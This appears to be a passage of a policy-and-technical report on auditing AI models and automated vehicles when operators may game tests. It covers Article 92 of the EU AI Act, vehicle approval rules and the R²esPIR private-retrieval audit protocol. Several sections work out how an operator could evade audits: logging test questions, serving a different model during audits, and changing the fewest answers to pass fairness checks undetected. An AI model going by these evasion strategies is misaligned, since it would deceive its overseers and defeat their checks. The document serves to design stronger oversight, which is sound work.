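A regulator can also use adverts supplied by users to check whether the operator's own database is complete. If volunteers gave her 200 scam adverts, she could search for each one in Meta's Ad Library. She would have to include inactive adverts, because Meta changed the default search to exclude them, including scams it had already blocked.

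### New searches and compulsory access

A regulator who has only the public library can still change her keywords. In the example above, 950 scams remain after the platform cleaned the results for her old keywords, which now find none. If a new set is as good at finding scams as the old set once was, it will find about 48. A difference that large would be strong evidence that someone had cleaned the results for the old keywords, but she could detect it only by keeping some searches the same and changing others.

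The inspector's new keywords have to be hard to guess, since Meta prepared its lists in advance. She should also save the results the first time, because the search itself may set off a clean-up. The operator sees each new keyword when she uses it, unless she hides cryptographically which entries she reads. The legal obstacles are small when the database is public, although a platform may limit automated searches. The bigger problem is that she can't measure a trend reliably if her keywords keep changing.

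A law can instead require the operator to hand over data. The Digital Services Act makes large platforms give researchers access to public data, and further rules have given them access to some non-public data since 29 October 2025. An inspector can therefore ask for a random sample of adverts, which no list of keywords can provide. She must still protect the users whose data she receives, and the operator may claim that some of it is a trade secret.

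The operator also learns exactly what the inspector has asked for and prepares the answer itself. In a preliminary finding, the Commission said that Meta and TikTok had made access so complicated that researchers often received partial or unreliable data, according to tportal's *Europska komisija*. Godinot and colleagues mention other failures, including long delays and data errors that undermined published research. Such problems can spoil a test even if they are unintentional.

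Penalties can make an operator take such duties seriously. Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every scam advert from an unverified advertiser, and the company's staff calculated that disobeying would cost more than its entire profit there. Meta rushed to comply. But a regulator can fine an operator only for violations she can find, and to find them she needs a way to check the data she receives.

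Portland's auditor found in 2016 that the city's transport bureau had not verified the ride data that companies reported to it. Its officers' undercover rides could have served as canaries. The officers knew the time and place of each ride, so any ride missing from a company's records would have shown that the records were incomplete. Like any canary, the rides would have worked only if the company had not recognised the officers.

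## Who chooses the test in law: automated vehicles and general-purpose AI

In Europe and Japan, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it can sell an automated car, and the authority can have the car tested first. A developer of a general-purpose AI model needs no such approval in Europe or the United States, so outside evaluators mostly test at the developer's invitation. The table compares five arrangements that now give an outsider some right or chance to test.

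| Arrangement | Who chooses the test | Where it runs | Notice | What the operator learns | If the operator refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Approval authority, within published scenarios | Test track, then public roads | Full, since the maker applies | Scenario types beforehand, perhaps the values too | No approval |
| Draft UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Mostly the maker, with checks that an assessor selects | Simulation, track and road | Full, since the maker applies | Depends on how the assessor works | No approval |
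| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission's AI Office or its experts | Through the provider's interface or other access | Written request with a deadline | Purpose and reasons, plus any questions that reach its servers | Large fine |
| Illinois SB 315 | An outside auditor | In the developer's internal systems | Audit every year | Depends on the auditor | Breach of state law |
| White House accord | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | No legal penalty |

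### Published scenarios and unpublished values

Automated lane keeping lets a car steer itself and control its speed on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 km/h. The UN regulation on it has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to UN treaty records.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) lists the kinds of situation a car must handle on a test track, including stopping for an obstacle, following another vehicle and reacting when a car cuts in. The approval authority, or a testing body acting for it, selects the speeds, distances and bends in the road within the limits the maker declares for its system. The authority may also add other scenarios.

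The pass mark is public because it comes entirely from the regulation's technical requirements, which cover any combination of values within the system's limits. A maker therefore knows what to design for but not which cases the authority will pick, as with Europe's road test for emissions.

### A car cuts in

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h when a car doing 64 km/h moves into its lane. The difference is 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. Whether the automated car has to avoid a collision depends on how much time it has, and the regulation gives a formula for this:

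T > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second. T is the number of seconds until the cars would collide if neither changed speed, counted from when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The first term reflects braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds in effect allows for a short delay before full braking. When v is 10, the automated car must avoid the collision if T is more than about 1.18 seconds, which means a gap of more than about 11.8 metres.

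| Difference in speed | Time needed | Gap above which the car must avoid a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 36 km/h | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 72 km/h | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

Two further conditions are that the other car holds a steady speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before timing starts.

The authority might test a speed difference of 36 km/h with a gap of 13 metres, or 72 km/h with 45 metres. A maker that doesn't know which can't tune its car to one case, so its safest option is to build a car that satisfies the formula in every case. The authority must also include some collisions that no system could avoid. With a speed difference of 36 km/h and a gap of 5 metres, for example, the car may hit the other car, but it must not switch itself off or unreasonably change how it drives.

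The formula also protects the maker. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that most methods of generating critical tests don't account for what a vehicle can physically do, and so fail it for crashes it could not have prevented. An authority choosing tests in secret could make the same mistake, but the maker could check the result against the published limit.

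### How much the unknown values protect

The authority selects the values, but the annex on track tests does not require it to keep them secret from the maker. The testing body may run the tests itself or watch while someone else does, and if the maker's engineers run them, they have to know the values. The authority also records the values in a report so that others can repeat the test, but anyone who sees several reports may learn which values that authority prefers.

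The regulation also doesn't hide that a test is happening. The maker supplies the car and agrees with the authority how heavily to load it. A lane-keeping system works only on certain kinds of road, so engineers may have to alter its map data before it will switch on at a test track. They must document the change and make sure it doesn't affect the results. But altered map data is an even clearer sign of a test than the speed and distance Volkswagen's software relied on.

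A car that passes on the track must then pass a test on public roads, during which nobody may modify its driving systems. The road test can therefore expose a car that behaves well only when it recognises a track. It is less useful for testing rare events, because the authority can't arrange for a member of the public to cut in 13 metres ahead.

A few track tests leave most combinations untried. If a car fails in 2 per cent of the cases the regulation covers, ten cases chosen at random will miss the fault about 82 per cent of the time, and a hundred will miss it about 13 per cent of the time. Testing only the hardest cases would save inspectors effort, but it works only if a car that copes with those also copes with easier ones. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most were not consistent in this way. A car that avoids a collision when another vehicle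 cuts in 13 metres ahead may still hit one that cuts in 20 metres ahead.

Some regulators specify the test values. The EU has separate 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, and their recitals, as published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, refer to setting scenario parameters for both manufacturers and authorities. Common parameters make approvals easier to compare across countries, but they also make it easier for manufacturers to prepare for the tests.

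### The newer rules rely on the maker's own evidence

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first worldwide rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. The forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a corresponding UN Regulation on 24 June (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

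The global regulation does not bind anyone directly. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start bringing all or part of it into national law, and that a country that decides it cannot must give its reasons in writing. The corresponding UN Regulation, provisionally number 185, is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

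According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a chairman of the drafting group said the drafts rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass marks. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The maker chooses and runs most of the tests that supply this evidence.

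This makes sense because a fully automated car can meet far more situations than any list of track tests could include, and the maker knows its weak points better than a visiting inspector does. But the maker may also overlook a weakness through carelessness or leave it out to deceive.

The assessor can run confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (April 2026) proposed guidance under which she could consider the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case when choosing them. These are sensible places to look for weak points, but the maker wrote all of them and will probably have tested the same points itself. The guidance would also allow tests in simulation, where the maker would see every scenario she enters if it runs the simulator.

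Proposals by SAE, an engineering association, would reveal even more. Under its *ADS* (2026), an assessor who found a situation missing from the maker's evidence could tell the maker and request more test evidence under "agreed upon protocols". This is a reasonable way to complete a safety case, but a poor check on an operator who might cheat, because it reveals what the assessor wants to test. An assessor could do both by asking the maker to fill some gaps and keeping a few others undisclosed for her own tests.

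### Monitoring in service, and who keeps the record

Under Regulation 157, makers must also monitor safety-relevant incidents that the lane-keeping system causes after the car is sold, and report critical ones to the authority. The new global regulation includes monitoring and reporting after deployment too, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

Monitoring does not depend on a secret test, because ordinary traffic supplies the situations and nobody can prepare for a particular one. It also covers software that the maker changes after approval. *Assuring Regulatory Compliance of Connected and Automated Vehicles during their Operational Lifetime* (2023), a white paper by IAMTS and CITA, two associations of testing and inspection bodies, argues that nobody can give valid statistical proof of an automated car's safety before it goes on sale. It calls for independent inspections throughout the car's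 life. The associations have a commercial interest in this conclusion, since their members would carry out many of the inspections. The statistical point still holds, because serious crashes are so rare that a test fleet can't drive far enough to count them reliably.

The weakness is that the operator usually holds the record. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

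Cruise's staff met regulators the next day and played them video from the taxi. California's motor vehicle department later said it had seen only the part up to the first stop, and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it because they intended the video to show it. The firm also found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly.

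The company's first written reports to the federal road safety agency left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal agency $1.5 million. It later admitted submitting a false report and paid a criminal fine of $500,000.

The case involved no test. Cruise had the only good recording and chose how to present it, though nobody has shown that it altered the video. The state found out because two agencies had received different accounts and talked to each other. Other inspectors could compare accounts deliberately, which takes little effort. They could also require the operator to send the complete recording automatically after any collision, before its staff decide what to say about it.

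The in-car recorder that Regulation 157 requires is meant to establish how the system and the driver interacted, including which of them was in control, so it would have been little help in finding out what happened to the pedestrian.

Inspectors can also collect their own evidence. Since September 2020, EU countries have had to test cars already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 newly registered the year before. An authority could rent a car for this, as the West Virginia researchers did. Testing an automated car would be harder to hide, because the car may report its location to the maker, and a day of repeated emergency stops at a test track would be easy to notice.

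### Article 92: the European Commission's power to test AI models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate them to check whether a provider is obeying the Act, if the information it has already requested is not enough. The Office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate EU-wide risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. In both cases it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

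The Commission may appoint experts to do the testing, including members of the panel, but they must be qualified and independent of AI providers. The Commission can ask for access to the model through a programming interface, which lets another computer send the model questions, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

The provider learns that a test is coming, because the request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline and the possible fines. Before requesting access, the AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards. The article does not require the office to show the provider its questions or explain how it will score the answers, so in principle it can keep both secret.

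The provider receives the test questions as soon as an expert sends them through its interface. The Act's article on confidentiality requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect what they obtain in their work, including trade secrets and source code. It lists effective inspections among the interests to protect, but it doesn't specifically ban a provider from logging or studying test questions. The EU's voluntary code includes a promise not to do so, but an evaluator can't check whether a provider keeps it.

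Access to source code would not hide the questions from the provider either. The code that runs a language model is fairly short, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, so an expert would also need a copy of the weights to run the test on her own computers. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" may be broad enough to cover this, although the article doesn't mention weights and a provider would probably resist handing them over.

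Unlike a voluntary evaluator, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply. Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so the public may hear of a case only if it ends in an order or a fine. Under the Act, the Commission must adopt implementing rules that set out the detailed arrangements, including how it selects experts. Those rules are the natural place for a ban on recording test questions, or a right to run the test on hardware that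 the provider can't read.

The Commission can also test without notice by opening an ordinary customer account. That would let it check what the public receives, but not a version without safeguards. It could put some of the same questions to both the public service and the version the provider supplies under Article 92. If the answers differed by more than chance and the safeguards together could explain, the Commission would have grounds to ask whether the supplied version was the model that people use.

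### Audit laws in American states

American states have begun with rules about auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the 2026 measures. The coalition is an advocate for these laws, and its staff gave input on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones.

In Illinois, SB 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, update it annually, and have an independent audit every year. The law also covers the auditor's access and how the results are kept and published. NPR reported that no law required outside evaluations of AI models. The Illinois law isn't necessarily an exception, because an auditor could establish from records and interviews that a company had followed its framework without testing its models.

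California passed two connected measures. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which would check AI companies. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and only registered auditors may offer or carry out AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

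The Transparency Coalition describes these measures as specifying who may audit, how often, and what happens to the results. None of the provisions it lists keeps a test hidden from the developer, but the California working groups could add such a provision when they write their procedures.

The Coalition compares the new AI audits to financial audits, which could serve as a model. International standards require a financial auditor looking for fraud to make some of her procedures unpredictable. For example, she might count the stock at a warehouse without telling the company beforehand which one she will visit. An AI auditor could similarly choose for herself which records to read, which staff to interview and which questions to ask the model, and announce her choices as late as possible.

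### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, they agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord defines neither who qualifies as an auditor nor what independence requires, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors. Her criticism doesn't depend on that remedy, since a regulator could also fill the gap by employing its own inspectors.

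Desai's remedy is for assessors to explain their methods and use defined criteria so that readers can judge the results, but this would also help an operator tune its system to the test. Assessors could publish the criteria and withhold the questions, much as the vehicle authorities publish scenarios but choose the values themselves.

Some AI companies have offered more than the accord asks for. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, partly to confirm that any slowdown in development is real. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not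 a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

Days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement. Accenture already had a contract with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company disclosed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

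An embedded evaluator can't keep most of her tests secret, because she works on the company's premises and probably on its computers. But she may learn things that a hidden test can't reveal, because she can read incident reports, compare the company's internal results with the published ones, and ask the engineers what worries them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Similarly, the people who wrote Volkswagen's engine software could have explained in an afternoon what took outsiders years to work out.

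Chiodo also expects embedded auditors to make friends at the company and then find the company harder to criticise. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who directs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both object to the company's right to redact. Amodei's promise not to suppress unfavourable findings has some value, but a finding about how a company evades a test will often contain proprietary details, and the company would decide which ones to remove. The promise would be easier to believe if an outside arbiter could read the full report.

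Outside evaluators also have ties to AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, disclosed that working with unreleased models and using companies' products for free give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It shares a building with some AI companies' staff, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with employees of those companies. METR takes no other payment from AI companies and has adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met the companies' staff during their careers.

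SecureBio had four days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, and narrowed its assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. An approval authority that gets too little time with a car can withhold approval until it gets more, whereas SecureBio could only disclose how little time it had.

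## Hiding which answers the inspector reads: the R²esPIR protocol

Godinot and colleagues designed an audit protocol that uses private information retrieval to keep the operator from learning which of its answers the inspector reads. They call it R²esPIR, short for "Robust Research audit APIs enabled by Private Information Retrieval". The protocol suits a regulator who can order a company to cooperate but can't see its model.

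### Why a known test is weak

The audit measures the demographic parity gap, which is the model's approval rate for one group minus its approval rate for the other. In the loan example, an operator who knows the 400 questions can hide a gap that is 0.01 over the limit by changing two answers. Unequal groups make this easier. If only 40 of the 400 applicants belonged to one group, one changed answer would move that group's rate by 0.025.

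The inspector's defence is to include canaries. Godinot and colleagues calculate her chance of catching the operator as

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number of answers the operator changed, and k is the number of canaries. An unrecognised canary has an m/n chance of being among the changed answers. The factor q is the chance that the operator does not recognise a canary, since it would leave a recognised one alone. One canary therefore fails to reveal the changes with probability 1 − qm/n, and all k fail with probability (1 − qm/n)^k. With five canaries, q = 0.8 and two changed answers out of 400, the inspector catches the operator about 2 per cent of the time.

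The formula assumes that the inspector knows what the model would answer. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the canaries' answers from crowd workers or from the operator's public service. Crowd workers can judge which answer is right, but even an honest model sometimes gets it wrong. One model in the paper's experiments predicts whether offenders will reoffend and is right only about two-thirds of the time, so it would get about seven of 20 canaries wrong without any cheating. The public service gives the model's own answers, but the inspector has to pass as a customer to use it, which for a loan model means submitting applications.

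### Reading an answer without revealing which one

In R²esPIR, the two sides agree on a large candidate set, for example 2,000 applicants, half from each group. The inspector can draw it from public data or the operator can supply it, and each side may ask for additions or deletions until the set resembles the real customers. The operator then runs its model on all 2,000, stores the answers in a table and sends the inspector a commitment to that table. She picks 400 entries at random, reads them without the operator learning which ones, and passes or fails the model based on the gap between the two groups' answers in those 400.

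The inspector could hide her choice by downloading the whole table, but the operator may object because its answers reveal something about a model it wants to keep secret. Private information retrieval lets her ask for one entry at a time. In its simplest form, she sends the operator a list of encrypted numbers, one for each entry, with a 1 at the entry she wants and a 0 everywhere else. The operator can't tell which number is the 1, but this kind of encryption lets it multiply each number by the matching answer and add up the results without decrypting anything.

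Suppose the table holds the answers 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and she wants the fourth. The sum is

(0 × 1) + (0 × 0) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1

The operator returns this sum, still encrypted, and only the inspector can decrypt it. The operator has to process every entry each time because skipping one would reveal that the reader didn't want it, as the Ethereum Foundation's *A Sharded PIR Design* explains.

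R²esPIR uses a version of this that de Castro and Lee (2024), in *VeriSimplePIR*, built on an encryption method with a fairly simple formula. If x is the list of zeros with a single 1, the inspector sends

u = As + e + Δx

A is a public table of random numbers, s is her secret key, e is a list of small random errors, and Δ is a number much larger than those errors. All the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed value, like hours on a clock, and without s the list u looks random. The operator multiplies u by its table of answers, D, and returns

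Du = (DA)s + De + ΔDx

The inspector received DA before the reading began, so she can subtract (DA)s. That leaves ΔDx plus the small errors De. Rounding to the nearest multiple of Δ removes the errors and gives her Dx, which contains the answer she wanted. Most of the operator's work is calculating DA, which it does only once.

A dishonest operator might still change the table between reads. It might also corrupt one entry and wait for a complaint, which would reveal that the inspector had read that entry. De Castro and Lee block both tricks by using DA as the commitment. The inspector also obtains sums of randomly chosen rows of the table, using encryption to hide which rows she chose, and checks every later reply against them. A wrong reply has at most an even chance of agreeing with any one sum, so it has almost no chance of agreeing with a hundred. If a reply fails, she must discard the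 sums and obtain new ones, because the operator may have learned something from the failure.

The protocol protects the operator less than the inspector. Godinot and colleagues write that the inspector learns only the answers she asks for, but in de Castro and Lee's scheme the list x selects a whole column of the table, which the reader decrypts before picking out her entry. If the operator arranged 2,000 answers in a square of 45 by 45, each reply would contain 45 of them, and 400 random reads would almost certainly reveal every column. The commitment isn't designed to hide the table from the reader either, because de Castro and Lee didn't need it to. An operator who insists on revealing only 400 answers would need a stronger tool, such as oblivious transfer, which also keeps the other entries from the reader.

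### How many answers must a cheat change?

The operator can no longer adjust only the 400 answers the inspector reads, because it doesn't know which they are. If it narrows the gap across all 2,000 to exactly the limit, the gap in the inspector's sample will exceed the limit about half the time. To pass more reliably, it has to narrow the gap further to allow for sampling error.

Theorem 1 in the paper gives a number of changes that is enough:

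m = (excess + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

The excess is how far the true gap lies above the limit, and δ is the risk of failing the operator will accept. The smaller group has n_min members among the answers read and N_min among all the candidates. Suppose the excess is 0.01, the operator wants a 95 per cent chance of passing, and the inspector reads 200 answers from each group of 1,000 candidates. The square root is then about 0.21, and the operator changes 220 answers. With N = 2,000 in place of n, the detection formula gives five canaries about a 37 per cent chance of catching the changes, compared with 2 per cent in the known test.

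The theorem shows that 220 changes are enough for a deceptive operator, but fewer will do. Godinot and colleagues describe 220 as the number of changes their protocol forces on the operator, which the theorem doesn't show. The bound is loose because it relies on a worst-case inequality, and real samples vary less. A refinement in the paper's appendix accounts for the inspector drawing a fifth of a finite table and lowers the figure to 198.

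A normal approximation lowers it much further. If both approval rates are near one half, the gap in the sample has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.25/200 × 0.8) ≈ 0.045

where 0.8 corrects for sampling from a finite table. A 95 per cent chance of passing requires a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 0.074. The operator therefore changes (0.01 + 0.074) × 1,000, or about 84 answers, and the canaries catch it about 16 per cent of the time. With approval rates near 10 per cent, samples vary less still, and about 55 changes are enough.

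| Operator's choice, with a gap 0.01 over the limit | Answers changed | Chance that the measured gap passes | Chance that five canaries catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known test: change the fewest answers | 2 of 400 | Certain | 2% |
| Hidden reading: change nothing | 0 of 2,000 | About 41% | 0% |
| Hidden reading: bring the gap to the limit | 10 of 2,000 | About 50% | 2% |
| Hidden reading: aim for a 95% pass | 84 of 2,000 | About 95% | 16% |
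| Hidden reading: follow Theorem 1 | 220 of 2,000 | Almost certain | 37% |

Ten changes in 2,000 are the same share as two in 400, so the canaries are no more likely to catch them. A bigger table makes the operator falsify more answers, but it doesn't by itself make the falsification easier to detect. The improvement comes from the operator not knowing which answers the inspector will read, and this uncertainty shrinks as she reads more. If she read 1,600 of the 2,000 answers, she would measure the gap much more precisely, but the operator would need only about 29 changes for a 95 per cent chance of passing, and five canaries would catch the falsification about 6 per cent of the time.

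Adding canaries makes detection much more likely. With fifty, the chance of catching the operator who changes 84 answers would be about 82 per cent, but the chance of catching two changes in the known test would be only 18 per cent.

Hidden reading helps proportionally less when the violation is larger. An operator with a gap 0.10 over the limit has to change 20 answers in the known test, and five canaries catch it 18 per cent of the time. With hidden reading, the operator needs about 174 changes for a 95 per cent chance of passing, and the canaries catch it 30 per cent of the time.

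### The rule has to be loose

The theorem also applies only if the limit is at least as large as the margin, because the operator has to bring the gap down to the limit minus the margin, and a gap can't be smaller than zero. With 200 answers read from each group, the margin is about 0.21, so the rule has to allow a gap at least that large. Such a rule would let a bank approve 60 per cent of one group and 39 per cent of the other.

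Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the true gap is 0.06. The operator can at most remove the gap, which takes 60 changes. It then passes about 74 per cent of the time, and five canaries catch it about 11 per cent of the time. An honest operator whose model has no gap would also pass only about 74 per cent of the time. Failing about one in four such models is hard to defend, so the inspector would have to read more answers, which would reduce the margin a cheating operator needs.

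### Results on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to records of credit-card clients, to the COMPAS data on reoffending and to HateDay, a collection of tweets for testing hate-speech detection. They trained a standard decision-tree model on each dataset and measured its gap between groups. Then they set the limit at half that gap and calculated how many answers an operator would change to pass, assuming that the inspector reads half of the candidates. The detection rates also come from the formula, with q = 0.8, so nobody actually tried to catch a cheat. These are the results for 50 canaries:

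| Data and groups compared | Gap | Changes, known test | Changes, hidden reading | Caught, known test | Caught, hidden reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, education | 0.044 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 0.009 | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit cards, age | 0.027 | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
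| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection roughly doubles in most rows, but this follows from how Godinot and colleagues set up the comparison. In all seven cases the limit was too tight for the theorem's condition, so they counted the changes needed to remove the gap entirely. The operator in the known test removes only half the gap, so it changes half as large a share of the answers, whatever the data.

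A cheating operator that calculated more carefully would change fewer answers. In the COMPAS race example, Godinot and colleagues assume that the operator wants an 80 per cent chance of passing. By the normal approximation, it would need to change about 94 answers, well below 156. Fifty canaries would then catch it about 75 per cent of the time, which is still better than 68 per cent but loses most of the reported gain.

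Unequal groups are a more basic problem. In HateDay the smaller group makes up only 8 per cent of the candidates, so an operator can close the gap by changing very few answers, and 50 canaries almost always miss them. Godinot and colleagues recommend building a candidate set with enough people from each group and sampling each group separately. They also suggest making the operator answer for the smallest group first, so that it has to make its last corrections in the larger group, where each change moves the gap less. But the order of the requests might reveal something about the test, and they haven't worked out how to prevent that.

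### The cost of private reading

The cryptography is fast enough for this use. Godinot and colleagues report that one private read from a 128 KiB table takes about 1.1 milliseconds and 8 KiB of traffic. A table of that size can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and reading 400 of them would take less than half a second. With an 8 GiB table, one read takes 3.6 seconds and 400 reads take about 24 minutes. These figures exclude the preparation before the first read, including the commitment.

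Newer schemes have made checking the replies more efficient. De Castro and Lee's check can't rule out table entries somewhat larger than allowed, so their encryption has to leave room for larger errors, which makes it slower. *Can Verifiable PIR Match the Online Efficiency of SimplePIR?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different commitment, which proves that the entries are within the exact range allowed. Compared with VeriSimplePIR, this cuts the operator's work during reading by more than 35 per cent and the traffic by about 20 per cent. A read takes 69 milliseconds from a 512 MB table and 1.24 seconds from a 16 GB one.

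For most audits, the larger computing load will come from running the model on 2,000 cases when the inspector wants only 400. The extra 1,600 cases add almost no computing for a loan model, but they would add 1,600 hours for a language model that spends an hour on each task.

### What a table of answers leaves out

The operator sees all the candidates and knows they are part of an audit. It could answer the whole set with a fairer model and keep using the old one for its customers. The commitment wouldn't reveal this, because it fixes the answers and not the model that produced them. Canaries would help only if their answers came from the service that customers use. If the fairer model differed from the old one on 10 per cent of the candidates, five such canaries with q = 0.8 would detect the switch about a third of the time. Zero-knowledge audits can tie answers to a particular model, but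 they require more computation and more cooperation from the operator.

R²esPIR lets the operator read every question, so it can't protect a test whose questions must stay secret. It would be poorly suited to asking a model about biological weapons or to reusing a benchmark the next year, since all 2,000 questions could end up in training data.

The operator could also exploit its influence over the candidate set. Godinot and colleagues let it propose cases and request deletions, and they acknowledge that passing may show little about behaviour outside the set if the set is not representative. An operator who knows where its model treats people unequally could plausibly argue that those cases are unusual and should be removed.

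The protocol also needs questions that both sides can write down beforehand. In many tests of AI agents this isn't possible, because each step depends on what the agent has just done. A task with ten steps and three possible actions at each step has 59,049 possible paths, and an agent that writes its own commands has far more than three choices, so no operator could fill in the table. Even a plain chatbot fits the protocol poorly, because it may answer the same question differently each time, while the table holds only one answer per question.

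A more general solution would let the inspector send encrypted questions that the model answers without decrypting them, so she would not need a shared candidate set. But the encrypted calculation would have to run through every layer of the network, and this approach often requires changes to the model. A private read takes only one multiplication by the table. Godinot and colleagues therefore present their fixed table as a compromise and R²esPIR as a proof of concept.

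### Using what the inspector already knows

Canaries are one way of using prior knowledge. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies an inspector who has collected her own examples and knows the right answer to each. Since honest models also make mistakes, she sets a threshold and suspects manipulation only if the model makes more errors on her examples than a competent model should.

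Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this fails if the operator knows her examples and her threshold. Some set of answers must be both fair and accurate enough to satisfy her. Otherwise, she would already know that the model was unfair and wouldn't need an audit. The operator has only to find such a set and send it. An inspector who relies on a public dataset is in this position.

Keeping the examples private helps, but how much depends on how unequally the right answers treat the two groups. If they treat the groups equally, an operator that makes the smallest changes needed to even out its own answers moves no further from the right ones, so the inspector never catches it with the threshold. The inspector has a good chance of catching the operator only when the right answers are unequal enough that forcing them to be equal introduces conspicuous errors.

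Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models to predict employment from Minnesota census data and to recognise features such as a smile in photographs of celebrities. To simulate a cheating operator, they took four published methods for making unfair models fairer and applied them only to the inspector's questions. The operator could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, often the model's whole gap. When the inspector had more examples, up to 5,000, the operator could hide almost none of the gap in recognising smiles, but could still hide some of it in the other tasks. Smiles are easy to recognise, so competent models make few errors and the inspector can set a strict threshold.

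Godinot and colleagues present R²esPIR as a way to relax the need for private knowledge, but it only partly does so. The operator may know all the candidates but must not know which of them are canaries.

### Would deeper access work better?

An inspector could also ask to see more of the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what different kinds of access add. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the number of queries each was allowed, its size and how much access it had to the internals of the model under test.

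Asking more questions improved estimates of a fairness gap more than seeing the model's internal layers did. With a reasonably large auditor, going from four questions to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the auditor can estimate it from the answers alone. This supports the basic design of R²esPIR, in which the operator supplies many answers but no access to the model's internals.

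The results were very different for catching a cheat. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers a question with the model's response to a similar case that has the opposite outcome. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, however many questions it asked. Seeing the model's numerical score for each case raised the auditor's result by 0.08 on average, and seeing the internal layers together raised it by about another 0.11.

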